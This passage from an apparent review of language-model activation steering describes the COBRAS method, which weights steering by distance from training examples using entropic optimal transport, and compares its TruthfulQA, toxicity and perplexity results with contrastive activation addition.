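An activation's position can also determine whether a method steers it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRAS, which uses position in both ways. It applies entropic optimal transport to individual examples instead of clusters and uses the result to weight their attraction and repulsion, much as kernel steering does. If a prompt's activation lies far from the training examples, COBRAS weakens the push or leaves the activation unchanged.

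Across four models, COBRAS scored 2.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher than contrastive activation addition on true and informative answers to TruthfulQA. CHaRS was not among the baselines, and the comparison did not match the methods on side effects, which can differ widely. In the toxicity results for Falcon 7B, contrastive activation addition reduced toxicity more than COBRAS (to 0.08 versus 0.14) but raised perplexity from 15 to 76, while COBRAS left it at 15.

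Dalili and colleagues also added a simpler test of distance from the training examples to four methods in Llama 3.1 8B, including contrastive activation addition. With this test, all four stayed close to the unsteered model's accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge, but scored 1.8 to 4.5 points lower on TruthfulQA. Steering with a single difference of means can therefore also largely preserve accuracy on unrelated prompts, without a separate displacement for each activation.
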